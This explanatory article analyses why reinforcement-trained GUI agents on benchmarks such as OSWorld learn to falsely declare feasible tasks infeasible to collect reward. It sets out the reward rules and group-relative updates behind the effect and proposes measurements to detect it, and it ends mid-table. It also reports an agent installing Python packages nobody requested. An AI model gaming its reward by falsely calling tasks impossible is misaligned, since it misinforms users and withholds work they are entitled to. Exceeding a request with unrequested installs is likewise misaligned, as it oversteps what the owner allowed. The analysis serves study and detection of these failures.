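# Reinforcement-learned GUI agents that declare feasible tasks infeasible to collect reward

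## How GUI agents are rewarded for saying a task cannot be done

A GUI agent is an AI model that operates a computer, phone or website through its graphical interface, using screenshots as input and issuing actions such as clicks and keystrokes. Developers often train these agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts tasks, each attempt is scored by a reward, and training makes the actions behind high-scoring attempts more likely. Some of the tasks may be infeasible, meaning that the agent cannot complete them with the software, permissions and actions it has. Some developers therefore give the agent an action, called a declaration here, that ends the attempt by stating that the task cannot be done, and they reward the agent for using it correctly. This reward can also lead an agent to give up on tasks that are hard but possible.

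*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of desktop tasks, includes one in which a user with several email accounts in the mail program Thunderbird asks for a unified inbox, which would show all the mail in one place. Thunderbird has this feature, but according to the benchmark's notes, even human users have to explore to find it. The agent also has to deal with a pop-up window. An agent might close the pop-up, open the account settings, scroll, find nothing called a unified inbox, and on its fifth step issue FAIL, the OSWorld action for declaring a task infeasible. The user would then wrongly believe that Thunderbird can't provide a unified inbox.

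The habit of issuing FAIL after a short look around may have earned full marks on some other task. *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), a post by XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group that maintains the benchmark, gives the example of a request to download an image in GIMP, an image editor. The lab counts this task as infeasible. An agent that opens a few GIMP menus, finds nothing and issues FAIL is right, and a trainer who wants honest agents has good reason to reward it. But the behavior is much the same in GIMP as in Thunderbird, so training that strengthens it in one program can strengthen it in the other.

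### Episodes, rollouts and rewards

An episode begins with an instruction and a screenshot. The agent responds with an action, the computer carries it out and returns a new screenshot, and this repeats until the episode ends. In OSWorld, most actions are short pieces of Python code that move the mouse or press keys. The three special actions are WAIT, DONE (which ends the episode by reporting success) and FAIL. An episode also ends when the agent reaches a step limit, which Xie and colleagues set at 15.

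*Lost in Recovery* (2026) reproduces an OSWorld prompt for Claude Sonnet 4.6 under which the agent declares a task infeasible by writing [INFEASIBLE] anywhere in its response. The surrounding program detects the string, triggers the fail action and ends the task.

A rollout is one complete attempt at a task during training. Most GUI training gives each rollout an outcome reward, a single number assigned at the end. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual reward as 1 for completing the task and 0 at every earlier step, over attempts of 50 to 200 steps. This reward doesn't distinguish the steps that helped from those that didn't. *WebGym* (2026), which covers training for web agents, uses about the simplest version, in which the update raises the probability of every action in a successful rollout and ignores failed ones.

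One way to decide whether a rollout succeeded is to use a programmatic checker, which is code that reads files, databases or application state. In the OSWorld benchmark, for instance, one task asks the agent to delete Amazon's cookies, and the checker fetches the browser's cookie data and tests whether they are gone. The OSWorld team spent about two hours per task writing these checkers. Even so, Epoch AI, a research organization that reviewed the benchmark task by task, found serious errors in about 10% of tasks, some of them in the checking code.

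The alternative is a judge, a vision-language model that decides the reward from screenshots and actions. In *ZeroGUI*, Yang, Su and colleagues (2025) trained desktop and phone agents this way. They gave the judge every screenshot of a rollout, ran the judge four times, and counted the rollout as a success only if all four verdicts agreed. They withheld the agent's own written responses because false reports of success tended to mislead the judge. A judge can score tasks for which nobody has written a checker, but it makes many mistakes. On a sample that the researchers labeled by hand, only 61.5% of the rollouts that passed their voting judge had succeeded.

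### OSWorld's infeasible tasks

Of OSWorld's 369 Ubuntu tasks, 30 (8.1%) are infeasible by design. They come from real users' requests for features that software makers had dropped or that never existed.

The 30 infeasible tasks are spread unevenly across applications. They make up 10 of the 26 tasks for GIMP, 5 of the 23 for the code editor VS Code, and none of the 47 for the presentation program Impress. An agent whose first action on every GIMP task was FAIL would score 38% on GIMP, while the best agent that Xie and colleagues tested scored 23%.

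According to OSWorld's *DesktopEnv Interface Documentation*, the evaluation function for a task labeled infeasible returns 1 if the agent's last action was FAIL and 0 otherwise. The function does not check the screen, the earlier steps, or any reason the agent gave, although a designer could require such evidence. An agent that outputs FAIL on its first step therefore gets the same score as one that does so after searching every menu, and any changes the agent made along the way do not affect the score.

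For all other tasks, the code returns 0 if the last action is FAIL, before comparing any files or settings. An agent that had set up the unified inbox and then issued FAIL would therefore score 0.

The reward depends on a label that a person wrote in advance, and that label can be wrong. When XLANG Lab revised the benchmark in 2025, it found that it had marked a VS Code task infeasible because the built-in options could not customize the background as the user wanted, but agents did it with an extension. Other tasks labeled infeasible could be solved by using a second application. Under the old labels, an agent that found such a solution earned 0, while one that gave up earned 1. The right label is sometimes unclear, as when a user asks to switch off Bluetooth on a machine where it is already unavailable, which could count as either a success or an infeasible task. The lab's fixes included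 narrowing the instructions, for example by requiring agents to use only built-in features.

A task labeled feasible can also become impossible if it depends on a live website that gets redesigned. An agent that truthfully answered FAIL would then earn 0. By Epoch AI's count, about 10% of OSWorld tasks depend on live websites.

The 30 infeasible tasks and the FAIL rule described above belong to the original OSWorld benchmark. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* page now lets evaluators leave out eight tasks that need Google Drive, leaving 361, and points visitors to a successor released in June 2026. According to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page, the successor is a separate benchmark of 108 much longer tasks, graded on many weighted checkpoints.

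### Four outcomes, two payments

A task is either feasible or infeasible, and the agent either declares or doesn't. With a plain binary reward, the main outcomes look like this:

| Task | What the agent does | Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible | Finishes the task and reports success | Completion | 1 |
| Infeasible | Issues FAIL | Correct declaration | 1 |
| Feasible | Issues FAIL | False declaration | 0 |
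| Infeasible | Carries on, or reports success | Missed infeasibility | 0 |

Agents also very often attempt a feasible task and fail, which earns 0, the same reward as falsely declaring the task infeasible. The false declaration usually takes fewer steps. Whether giving up increases the agent's overall reward depends on how likely it was to finish the task and on what share of the tasks are infeasible.

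The table slightly simplifies OSWorld's reward, since some OSWorld checkers give partial credit for a partly finished task. An agent that issues FAIL forfeits that credit, unless the checker is strictly pass or fail and gives no partial credit.

Prompts often discourage agents from declaring a task infeasible too early. Xie and colleagues told the agent in their prompt not to "easily say" FAIL and to try its best. They still saw some agents give up readily and collect undeserved credit on infeasible tasks, notably Gemini Pro when it worked from screenshots alone. The vision version of Gemini Pro scored 23% on GIMP with only screenshots, but 0% when the researchers added the accessibility tree, a text listing of the elements on screen. Giving up readily would explain the gap, though the published GIMP scores do not separate feasible from infeasible tasks. These were general-purpose models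 following a prompt, so a model can be quick to issue FAIL before anyone trains it on this reward.

The prompts in *CURA* (2026), a system that raises alarms while computer-use agents run, are more careful. They tell a planning model to note any suspicion that a task is infeasible, perhaps because it needs missing hardware or a paid extension. They then tell a second model to attempt the task anyway, and to confirm the suspicion only if the attempt truly can't succeed. But under OSWorld's rule, an agent that skipped the attempt would get the same score, so training on that reward alone would do nothing to keep the agent following the instruction to try first.

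### The group-relative update

Hu and colleagues identify GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, as the dominant family of methods for training GUI agents through live interaction. Its core is a group-relative update. The agent attempts the same task several times (64 times in Yang and colleagues' runs), and the algorithm scores each rollout against the others:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

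*G* is the number of rollouts in the group, *R<sub>i</sub>* is the reward of rollout *i*, and *A<sub>i</sub>* is its advantage, which is how many standard deviations the reward lies above or below the group's average. Training makes the actions in a rollout more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. In *ZeroGUI*, every action in a rollout gets the same advantage.

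If two of eight rollouts of an infeasible task end in FAIL, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Those two rollouts each get an advantage of about +1.73, and the other six each get about −0.58. The +1.73 applies to the whole rollout, including any brief exploration before FAIL.

Now suppose there are eight rollouts of a feasible task. Two complete it, three try and fall short, and three issue FAIL within a few steps. The two completions get +1.73 and the other six rollouts get −0.58, so one that came within a click of finishing gets the same penalty as one that quit on step two.

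If no rollout completes the feasible task, all the rewards are 0 and so is their standard deviation. The agent has no difference in reward to learn from, and Yang and colleagues filter out such tasks, along with those that every rollout solves. A false declaration of infeasibility may therefore not be penalized on the feasible tasks the agent finds hardest.

*GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) describes a related shortcut in an agent trained to navigate between screens with a reward concentrated on the final turn. Early in training, the agent's reward rose quickly while its outputs became much shorter, because it had found a loophole instead of learning the click sequences the task required. The account does not mention infeasibility declarations, so this is not a direct example of the problem. The remedy was to reduce the variety of actions available to the agent. The equivalent for a desktop agent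 would be to remove FAIL, which would prevent correct declarations of infeasibility as well as false ones.

### Why correct declarations are worth paying for

An agent that gets no reward for stopping can score only by continuing, and sometimes it just loops. One agent that Xie and colleagues tested was asked to reduce the brightness of a photo in GIMP, a feasible task, and tried menu items at random until it ran out of steps. If the task had been infeasible, more attempts would not have helped.

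An agent told to use GIMP to cut a two-second section out of a video opened a terminal and used ffmpeg, a command-line video tool, instead. Epoch AI found that Claude Sonnet 4 installed two Python packages, which nobody had asked it to do, to extract contact details from some documents. OSWorld's checkers grade the final state and don't penalize unrequested changes like that, but the owner of a work computer might well mind. These cases show what an agent may do when it has no good way forward and doesn't stop, though none of them shows that a missing reward caused the behavior.

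Yang and colleagues made the one direct comparison from training. They had a vision-language model write some deliberately impossible tasks, for which the agent had to output FAIL, and trained agents with and without them. They tested the agents on OSWorld's tasks for Chrome, Thunderbird and the media player VLC. The agent trained with impossible tasks succeeded on 41.3% of the infeasible test tasks, compared with 22.1% for the agent trained without them. The researchers attribute the difference to overconfidence in the agent that never had to output FAIL. However, the three applications have only seven infeasible tasks between them, so the gap amounts to little more than one task and its size is unreliable. Including impossible tasks did not reduce success on the feasible tasks in that run, which was 25.4% with them and 24.2% without.

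## When declaring failure pays more than trying

Under a plain binary reward, the reward rule alone determines when giving up earns more reward than trying. OSWorld and *WindowsWorld* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks that span several Windows applications, both give a reward when the agent either reaches the goal or accurately predicts failure on an infeasible task.

### The break-even point

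Let *f* be the agent's probability that the task is infeasible, and let *s* be its chance of success if the task is feasible. An agent that issues FAIL on its first step earns 1 whenever the task is infeasible, so on average it earns *f*. An agent that tries and never declares earns 1 only if the task is feasible and it succeeds, which averages (1 − *f*)*s*. Declaring at once therefore pays more when

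$$s < \frac{f}{1-f}$$

In OSWorld, 8.1% of tasks are infeasible. If an agent can't tell feasible tasks from infeasible ones and completes fewer than 8.8% of the feasible ones, it would score higher by always giving up. If 30% of tasks were infeasible, that threshold would be 43%. If half were infeasible, even an agent that completed every feasible task would gain nothing by trying.

Yang and colleagues trained two models, which started on opposite sides of the OSWorld threshold. Before training, UI-TARS-7B-DPO completed 11.3% of feasible tasks and Aguvis-7B completed 2.4%. Aguvis-7B scored 3.0% on the whole benchmark, so it would have more than doubled its score by issuing FAIL on every task.

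The overall infeasible share is only a starting guess for *f*, because the agent also sees the instruction and the screen. OSWorld has 10 infeasible GIMP tasks and 16 feasible ones, so the threshold is 63% for an agent that knows only that the task uses GIMP. The threshold is 28% for VS Code and zero for Impress, which has no infeasible tasks. Giving up could therefore increase an agent's reward in one program and reduce it in another.

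An unfamiliar request also probably both raises *f* and lowers *s*, because a feature that doesn't exist and one that is three menus deep look the same in the first screenshot. A request for Thunderbird's unified inbox is an example.

All of this assumes that a false declaration earns 0, the same as a failed attempt. A penalty for false declarations would lower the threshold.

### Exploring before deciding

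An agent can also explore first and decide later. If it completes the feasible tasks that it is able to complete, and issues FAIL on all the others, it earns

$$f + (1-f)s$$

With *f* = 0.30 and *s* = 0.10, that comes to 0.37. Declaring at once earns 0.30, and trying without ever declaring earns 0.07. So exploring before declaring earns more than declaring at once if exploration carries no penalty and the agent has any chance of completing the task.

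To earn the full 0.37, the agent only has to recognize that it hasn't finished and issue FAIL before its steps run out, whether or not the task is infeasible. On a feasible task this FAIL is a false declaration, but the failed attempt would have earned 0 anyway (unless the checker gives partial credit), so declaring late doesn't reduce the reward under the binary rule. In the example, the agent would end 90% of the feasible tasks with a false declaration and still collect the most reward that its skill allows.

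How much a late declaration is worth to the user depends on how good the agent is. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a task is infeasible, given that the agent tried and failed, is

$$\frac{f}{f + (1-f)(1-s)}$$

After a failed attempt, the probability that the task is infeasible rises from 30% to only 32% for an agent with *s* = 0.10, but to 68% for one with *s* = 0.80. A weak agent's long, unsuccessful search is poor evidence that a feature doesn't exist, yet both agents get the same reward for a correct declaration.

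This choice is an optimal stopping problem. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) analyze language models that can abandon a chain of reasoning partway through for a fixed reward. The best policy stops when the expected value of continuing, including the chance to stop later, falls below that reward. For a GUI agent under the binary rule, the expected reward for stopping changes as the agent searches, because it equals the current probability that the task is infeasible. But the reason to keep going is similar, since an attempt that looks hopeless may recover. Davidov and colleagues call this the "option value of waiting".

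Their experiments on mathematics problems suggest that waiting before deciding whether to give up can greatly improve accuracy. The model Phi-3 solved 16% of a set of olympiad problems when it answered all of them. When it could abandon attempts partway through, and abandoned 90% of them, 64% of its remaining answers were correct, against 34% with the baseline methods. Issuing FAIL on the first step corresponds to deciding from the question alone, before an attempt has produced any evidence.

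Real agents also lose some correct declarations by exploring. They get lost, wrongly report success, or hit the step limit before issuing FAIL. Let *q* be the fraction of infeasible tasks that an exploring agent still ends with FAIL. Exploration then earns *fq* + (1 − *f*)*s*, and it beats an immediate FAIL only if

$$q > 1 - \frac{(1-f)s}{f}$$

With *f* = 0.30 and *s* = 0.10, *q* must exceed 77%. If every extra step carried a 2% risk of such a slip, exploration would be worthwhile for up to 13 steps. An unreliable agent can thus have a reason to declare a task infeasible early even if its designer doesn't penalize steps.

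### What each step costs

Many designers penalize each step, usually to stop agents from wandering. Exploration adds (1 − *f*)*s*, or 0.07 in the example, to the expected reward before any penalty. If the penalty is 0.01 per step, exploration that takes more than 7 steps beyond an immediate FAIL lowers the expected reward. Searching GIMP's menus could easily take longer than that. If the agent's chance of success is only 1%, exploration adds 0.007, which is less than the penalty for a single extra step.

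Discounting, which shrinks a reward a little for every step before it arrives, has a similar effect. The standard training objective that Hu and colleagues give for GUI agents includes a discount factor. *IterResearch* (2025), which trains agents for long research tasks, uses a mild factor of 0.995 per step and reports that trajectories became 5.7% shorter on average. In the running example, that factor allows up to 41 extra steps of exploration before declaring failure earns more reward on average. If the chance of success is 1%, the limit is 4 steps.

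It also matters which rollouts a length penalty applies to. *MobileRL* (2025), a training method for phone agents, reduces the reward of a successful rollout according to how much longer it was than the shortest success on the same task. A rollout that fails early still gets 0, so the rule gives agents no incentive to quit ordinary tasks. But on an infeasible task, success means issuing FAIL, and the shortest success is issuing it on step one. If a designer applied the rule to infeasible tasks at its strongest setting, an agent that searched for nine steps and declared failure on the tenth would get a tenth of the reward of one that declared it immediately. This is an inference from the formula, and *MobileRL* did not measure it.

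The reward in the *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026), also for phone agents, is riskier because failed rollouts can earn the efficiency bonus. Half of the trajectory reward is the fraction of necessary sub-goals that the agent reached. The other half, the efficiency bonus, is the number of necessary sub-goals divided by the number of steps taken. If that ratio is capped at 1, an agent that quits a task with four sub-goals on its first step gets 0.5, while one that reaches two of them in 20 steps gets 0.35. A judge also rates every action as necessary, useless or harmful, which may offset the advantage of quitting.

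A short step limit makes declaring more attractive by lowering *s*. A feasible task that takes 20 steps has a success rate of zero under a 15-step limit. If a trainer mixes such tasks with infeasible ones, the agent can't earn a reward on the long tasks but can easily earn one on the infeasible tasks. *EvoCUA* (2026), a report on training desktop agents, found that raising the limit from 15 steps to 50 improved its 32-billion-parameter model's score by 16.25 percentage points.

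### What a group of eight rollouts teaches

These calculations assume an ideal agent that knows *f* and *s*. An agent in training learns from the rollouts it happened to produce, without calculating either value, and group-relative updates can favor early declarations even where exploring would earn more.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out the exact update for rewards of 0 and 1. If *k* of the *G* rollouts succeed, each success gets an advantage of √((*G* − *k*)/*k*) and each failure gets −√(*k*/(*G* − *k*)). For groups of eight, three cases matter here:

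| Group of eight rollouts | Declaration | Neither declares nor completes | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infeasible task, two rollouts declare | +1.73 | −0.58 | none |
| Feasible task, no rollout completes it | 0 | 0 | none |
| Feasible task, one rollout completes it | −0.38 | −0.38 | +2.65 |

When no rollout completes a feasible task, the update doesn't discourage a false declaration. *Beyond Success and Failure* (2026) describes a related problem in GUI training, which is that binary rewards can't distinguish an agent that stops too soon from one that adds useless steps. In its example of stopping too soon, an agent reaches a Theme option and ends the task there.

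A single completion changes this, but not by much. The false declarations get −0.38, which is also what every honest failed attempt gets.

Consider a toy model in which a single parameter sets the agent's chance of declaring any task infeasible. Each update moves that parameter in proportion to the summed advantages of the rollouts that declared. An infeasible task with two correct declarations contributes +3.46 to the sum. A feasible task with one completion and three false declarations contributes −1.13, so it takes about three of these to offset one infeasible task. Feasible tasks that no rollout completes do not offset any of this increase. If 30% of tasks are infeasible, there are only 2.3 feasible tasks for each infeasible one, so the chance of declaring would rise even if every feasible task had a completed rollout.

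Changing the normalization does not help. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, skips the division by the standard deviation. An infeasible task then contributes +1.5 and a feasible task −0.375, so it takes four feasible tasks to cancel one infeasible task.

This upward push stops once all eight rollouts on an infeasible task declare it infeasible, because their rewards are then equal and the group has no further effect. Feasible tasks that the agent sometimes completes keep lowering the chance of a false declaration, so an agent that completes many of its tasks shouldn't end up declaring everything infeasible. But tasks it never completes provide no such correction, and its tendency to give up on them depends on what it learned from other tasks.

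How often a group has no completions depends on the agent's skill and on how often it gives up. If a rollout gives up before making a real attempt with probability *d*, it completes the task with probability *s*(1 − *d*), and the chance that none of eight rollouts does so is (1 − *s*(1 − *d*))<sup>8</sup>:

| Success rate when the agent tries | Never gives up | Gives up half the time | Gives up 90% of the time |
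|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6% | 27% | 78% |
| 5% | 66% | 82% | 96% |
| 1% | 92% | 96% | 99% |

The more often an agent gives up, the rarer the completions that would correct it. Suppose an agent completes a task 30% of the time when it tries. If it never gives up, a group of eight attempts will nearly always include at least one completion. If it gives up 90% of the time, about four groups in five contain none, and the false declarations in those groups go uncorrected. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) develops a theory of this kind of collapse for language models that answer questions.

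Larger groups help up to a point. Yang and colleagues used 64 rollouts per task. If an agent succeeds on 5% of its attempts at a task, a group of that size contains no completions only 4% of the time when the agent always tries, but 73% of the time when it gives up on nine rollouts in ten. Many trainers can't run 64 because each rollout occupies a computer or phone emulator. In *MobileGUI-RL*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained phone agents with eight rollouts per task for a model of 7 billion parameters and only four for a model of 32 billion.

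### Filtering and length weighting

Yang and colleagues dropped tasks whose rollouts all earned the same reward, a filter called dynamic sampling. *DAPO* (2025) introduced it for training language models on mathematics, replacing the discarded problems with new ones. Adding dynamic sampling raised the *DAPO* model's score on a mathematics competition from 42 to 50. Shi and colleagues used the filter to remove groups in which every rollout failed.

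The filter leaves the gap in place, because discarding a group that had no effect puts no pressure on false declarations.

Filtering can also change the mix of tasks that the agent learns from. Suppose a batch has 30 infeasible tasks and 70 feasible ones. The agent correctly declares each infeasible task in some attempts and misses it in others, so all 30 remain after filtering. It completes 30 of the feasible tasks in a few attempts but never completes the other 40, which are filtered out. The designer chose an infeasible share of 30%, but infeasible tasks make up 50% of the tasks that affect training. Selecting tasks of middling difficulty in advance, as the *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* describes, could shift the mix in the same way if infeasible tasks are added separately.

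*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) describes an effect of dynamic sampling that partly works in the other direction. On problems that a model usually gets wrong, the filter amplifies the push away from observed failures more than the push towards the rare successes. For a GUI agent, this would strengthen the push away from false declarations on hard tasks that it occasionally completes. But it would push the agent equally away from honest attempts that fell short, and it would still require at least one completion in the group.

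Some training rules give short rollouts extra weight. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) showed that the original GRPO formula divides each response's contribution by its length, so a short correct response gets a larger update and a long incorrect one gets a milder penalty. Dividing by the length of the whole rollout when training a GUI agent would also favor quick, correct declarations of infeasibility.

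*EvoCUA* proposes dividing each rollout's advantage by its number of steps. An advantage of +1.73 then becomes 0.87 per step for a two-step declaration of infeasibility, but 0.12 per step for a 15-step completion. The rule also penalizes a two-step false declaration more heavily per step than a 15-step failed attempt (−0.29 against −0.04), but only if another rollout in the group completed the task. Yang and colleagues' formula weights all steps equally, so quick declarations get no per-step bonus in their runs.

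### How the habit reaches hard tasks

The agent uses the same network weights for every task, so a habit of issuing FAIL in GIMP can carry over to Thunderbird. The agent learns from successful rollouts that it can be worth searching beyond the first few menus, but tasks it never completes produce no such rollouts.

Training on easy math problems can hold back progress on hard ones. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, trained a language model on 256 problems it almost never solved, and then on a mixture of those problems with 256 easier ones. With the mixture, the model made faster early progress on the hard problems but leveled off below what it reached with the hard problems alone. They attribute this to "ray interference", a tendency of training to concentrate on tasks that already yield reward.

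An infeasible task is among the easiest for an agent that already issues FAIL sometimes, because that one action earns the full reward. Such tasks might therefore draw training away from hard feasible tasks in the same way. This is an inference, because the mathematics problems offered no reward for declaring a problem unsolvable.

Given the reward rule and the update, false declarations should concentrate on feasible tasks where the agent's success rate is close to zero. Giving up on these tasks barely lowers the overall score in the short run. If an agent attempts 100 such tasks and completes 2% of them, declaring them all infeasible loses only two completions.

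The greater harm comes later, because the agent would have learned from those rare completions. Before Yang and colleagues trained it, UI-TARS-7B-DPO succeeded in 11.3% of its attempts at OSWorld's feasible tasks, but given four tries at each task, it completed 18.5% of them at least once. The gap comes from tasks that it can do but usually doesn't, where a group-relative update has successes to reinforce. If the agent learns to issue FAIL on step five, it stops producing those occasional successes and may remain unable to complete the task for the rest of training.

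Qu and colleagues found that a model can learn to solve problems it initially fails without help. When they gave their model the opening of a human-written solution, some of its attempts succeeded, and training on those successes later helped it solve hard problems without the hint. Bonuses for more varied output, a standard way to encourage exploration, did not make the hard problems solvable. A trainer who notices late in a run that an agent is giving up early therefore can't count on extra randomness to fix it.

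Shi and colleagues come closest to reporting the predicted pattern in GUI agents. They write that agents trained on sparse rewards often learn to "give up" early on difficult or ambiguous tasks. They add a penalty for early exits but don't say how often agents gave up. Their judge rewarded only completed tasks, so this behavior doesn't require a reward for FAIL. It may be enough that quitting earns the same reward as trying and failing.

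A trainer could check the prediction by grouping feasible tasks by the agent's success rate before training, then comparing the trained agent's early declarations of infeasibility across the groups. If false declarations rise just as much on tasks the agent used to complete often, the cause is probably something else, such as wrong feasibility labels or a judge that accepts false declarations.

### How easily an agent learns to stop

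The habit matters more because agents learn quickly when to stop. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, Sahu and Pandey (2026) used copies of real websites to measure how reliably training could teach different corrections to Holo3-35B-A3B, a computer-use model. On the copy of Fiverr, a marketplace for freelance work, the agent sometimes placed the right order and then went on to place another. It had to learn to issue done(), the action that ends an episode by reporting completion. On other sites, it had to learn to click a particular spot or fill in a particular field.

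They trained each correction with five random seeds and tested it on screens from fresh runs, using only screens where the correction was the right action:

| Correction | Before training | After training (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Issue done() after the order | 0.00 | 0.97 ± 0.06 |
| Click the right form field | 0.00 | 0.71 ± 0.26 |
| Click a filter button | 0.05 | 0.53 ± 0.35 |
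| Fill in a missing field with suitable text | 0.00 | 0.14 ± 0.04 |

The stop action was the easiest to install, even though the untrained model gave it by far the lowest probability of three corrections Sahu and Pandey compared. They conclude that ease of installation depends on how constrained the action is, since a stop is one fixed token and a click needs precise coordinates. The ordering held on a second model, Fara-7B, where the stop action reached 1.00 over three seeds and a coordinate click reached 0.81, though those tests used only 11 and 7 screens.

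Like done(), FAIL is a single fixed action that ends the episode, so an agent may over-learn it just as easily. This is an inference, because done() reports success and Sahu and Pandey did not train or test declarations of infeasibility. The 0.97 also does not measure whether the agent stops at the right time, because stopping was correct on every test screen. In one setting, after training on only eight examples, the agent issued done() on some screens where the task was still incomplete.

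*EvoCUA* offers a second hint, based on more than a thousand training experiments. It calls the distribution of the action that ends an episode "the most critical control variable" and reports that its models learned to recognize failure quickly but needed a carefully chosen proportion of examples to recognize success. It gives no rate of false infeasibility declarations, and its main results come from fine-tuning on selected trajectories and preference pairs, not from the group-relative updates described above.

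Sahu and Pandey's results also suggest a limit on the risk. They trained the stop action, done(), with a reward term and with imitation of a stronger model's corrections, then tested each part separately. With imitation alone, the agent learned to issue done() on every test screen. The reward alone didn't teach it to do so on any of them, because the untrained agent never issued done() on those screens and there was nothing to reinforce. By the same logic, an agent that never issues FAIL won't learn to overuse it from a reward alone. The agents most at risk are those that already declare tasks infeasible occasionally, either because a prompt offers the action or because earlier fine-tuning included examples of it.

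## Measuring false declarations, and what published training runs show

A trainer can't tell from an agent's overall success rate whether it declares feasible tasks infeasible. On OSWorld, an agent that issues FAIL on the first step of every task scores 8.1%, because 30 of the 369 tasks are infeasible. Yang and colleagues list earlier scores of 5.0% for GPT-4o and 5.4% for Gemini-Pro-1.5, so this agent would have beaten both and tied with CogAgent-9B, a model built to operate graphical interfaces.

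The overall score can hide false declarations in stronger agents too. Suppose an agent completes 102 of the 339 feasible tasks and correctly declares 15 of the 30 infeasible ones, for a score of 31.7%. If further training teaches it to declare all 30 but also to give up on 15 feasible tasks it used to complete, its score is still 31.7%. It could also start issuing FAIL on the 237 feasible tasks it was already failing, and it would lose only any partial credit it had earned on them.

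### What to measure

The most direct measurement is the false-declaration rate:

$$\text{false-declaration rate} = \frac{\text{attempts on feasible tasks that end in a declaration}}{\text{all attempts on feasible tasks}}$$

A trainer should also compute the share of failed attempts that end in a declaration, since an agent's false-declaration rate can fall simply because it fails less often. Suppose an agent ends half of its failed attempts with FAIL. If its success rate on feasible tasks rises from 20% to 60%, its false-declaration rate drops from 40% to 20%, even though it still ends half of its failed attempts with FAIL.

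Some declarations counted as false will be correct, because a website has changed or a task was mislabeled as feasible. Someone needs to read a sample of them before trusting the rate.

The second measurement is recall, the fraction of attempts on infeasible tasks that end in a declaration. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026), which covers tool-using agents, defines the False Continue Rate as the probability that an agent continues with an infeasible task, which is one minus recall. It also compares how many tokens an agent uses on infeasible tasks when it stops early and when it continues until it fails. These measures use only infeasible tasks, so an agent that immediately declares every task infeasible looks ideal on all of them.

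High recall can therefore coexist with any false-declaration rate. An agent that declares 90% of infeasible tasks and 90% of feasible ones infeasible isn't distinguishing between them. An agent with a much lower false-declaration rate can still mislead many users, because feasible tasks are much more common. On OSWorld, an agent with 90% recall and a 20% false-declaration rate would make 27 correct declarations and about 68 false ones, so a user told that a task was impossible would be misinformed about 72% of the time.

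Recall on OSWorld is also imprecise because the benchmark has only 30 infeasible tasks, so each one changes recall by 3.3 percentage points. If an agent correctly declares 27 of them infeasible, a 95% confidence interval for its true recall runs from about 74% to 97%.

#### Splitting the rates by difficulty

The average rate of false declarations across all feasible tasks can be low even when the rate on the hardest ones is high. A trainer should therefore first run the base model on each task, group the tasks by how often it succeeds, and measure the rate in each group.

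These runs should leave the declaration action out of the prompt. Otherwise, a task the base model usually gives up on will look like one it can't do. Four attempts per task are too few, because a model that completes a task 20% of the time will fail all four attempts 41% of the time. With 16 attempts, that falls to 3%.

A stronger model can then attempt the tasks that the base model never completed. If it completes one with the same software and permissions, the task is feasible, and any declaration that it is infeasible is false. If neither model succeeds, the task may be wrongly labeled feasible, so a person should try it before anyone counts those declarations as errors.

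The infeasible tasks need a similar split. No model can complete them, so the trainer has to group them another way, for example by how often the base model or the stronger model declares them infeasible. If recall rises only on tasks that both models already recognized as infeasible, training has probably taught the agent little about harder cases.

#### Steps before declaring

The number of steps before a declaration shows whether the agent searched first or gave up immediately, which the reward alone doesn't reveal. A trainer should record the share of declarations made on the first step and the full distribution of step counts, separately for feasible and infeasible tasks, because an average can hide a cluster of immediate declarations among long searches. The trainer can also compare these counts with the length of the stronger model's successful attempts. If that model needed 12 steps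 to complete a task and the trained agent regularly declares it infeasible on step 3, the agent is probably stopping too soon. If recall on infeasible tasks stays steady while the step count falls, the agent could be recognizing impossible requests more efficiently, or it could have stopped looking. The false-declaration rate on hard feasible tasks would help to tell which.

#### Checkpoints, repeated attempts and seeds

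All of these rates should be measured on the same held-out tasks at every saved checkpoint, including the one before training. A final measurement alone can't show whether the agent learned the habit during training or had it already. Training also needs to be repeated with several seeds, because Sahu and Pandey's results varied widely between seeds.

Repeating each task matters because the same agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, ran a GPT-5 agent ten times on each OSWorld task. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of tasks, but all ten times on only about 36%. A Qwen agent was inconsistent even without randomness in its word choice. It averaged 29.3% success but completed only 16.6% of tasks in all three attempts.

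Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues compare two settings with McNemar's test, which looks at the tasks whose outcome changed. A trainer could apply the same test to false declarations at two checkpoints:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

Here *b* is the number of feasible tasks that the agent has started to declare infeasible in most attempts, and *c* is the number for which it has stopped doing so. If *b* is 30 and *c* is 12, the result is 7.7, above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. The test compares only two checkpoints, so the trainer would still have to repeat it across seeds.

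### A training run that reduced correct declarations

Yang and colleagues report success rates on all of OSWorld and on its feasible subset, before and after reinforcement learning. Readers can use the two figures from each stage to calculate how many infeasible tasks the agents got right.

The agent first trained on 725 tasks written by GPT-4o, some of them deliberately infeasible. It then trained on OSWorld's test tasks, with rewards from the vision-language judge instead of OSWorld's checkers.

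Before training, UI-TARS-7B-DPO passed 17.7% of the 369 tasks and 11.3% of the 339 feasible ones. The difference between the two counts is the number of infeasible tasks it passed:

$$(0.177 \times 369) - (0.113 \times 339) = 65.3 - 38.3 = 27.0$$

So the untrained agent earned credit on about 27 of the 30 infeasible tasks, a recall of 90%. Those tasks made up 8% of the benchmark but 41% of the agent's passes. After both stages of training, the same calculation (74.5 − 53.6) gives about 21 tasks, a recall of 70%.

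| Agent | All tasks | Feasible subset | Infeasible tasks passed (derived) | Infeasible tasks as a share of all passes (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
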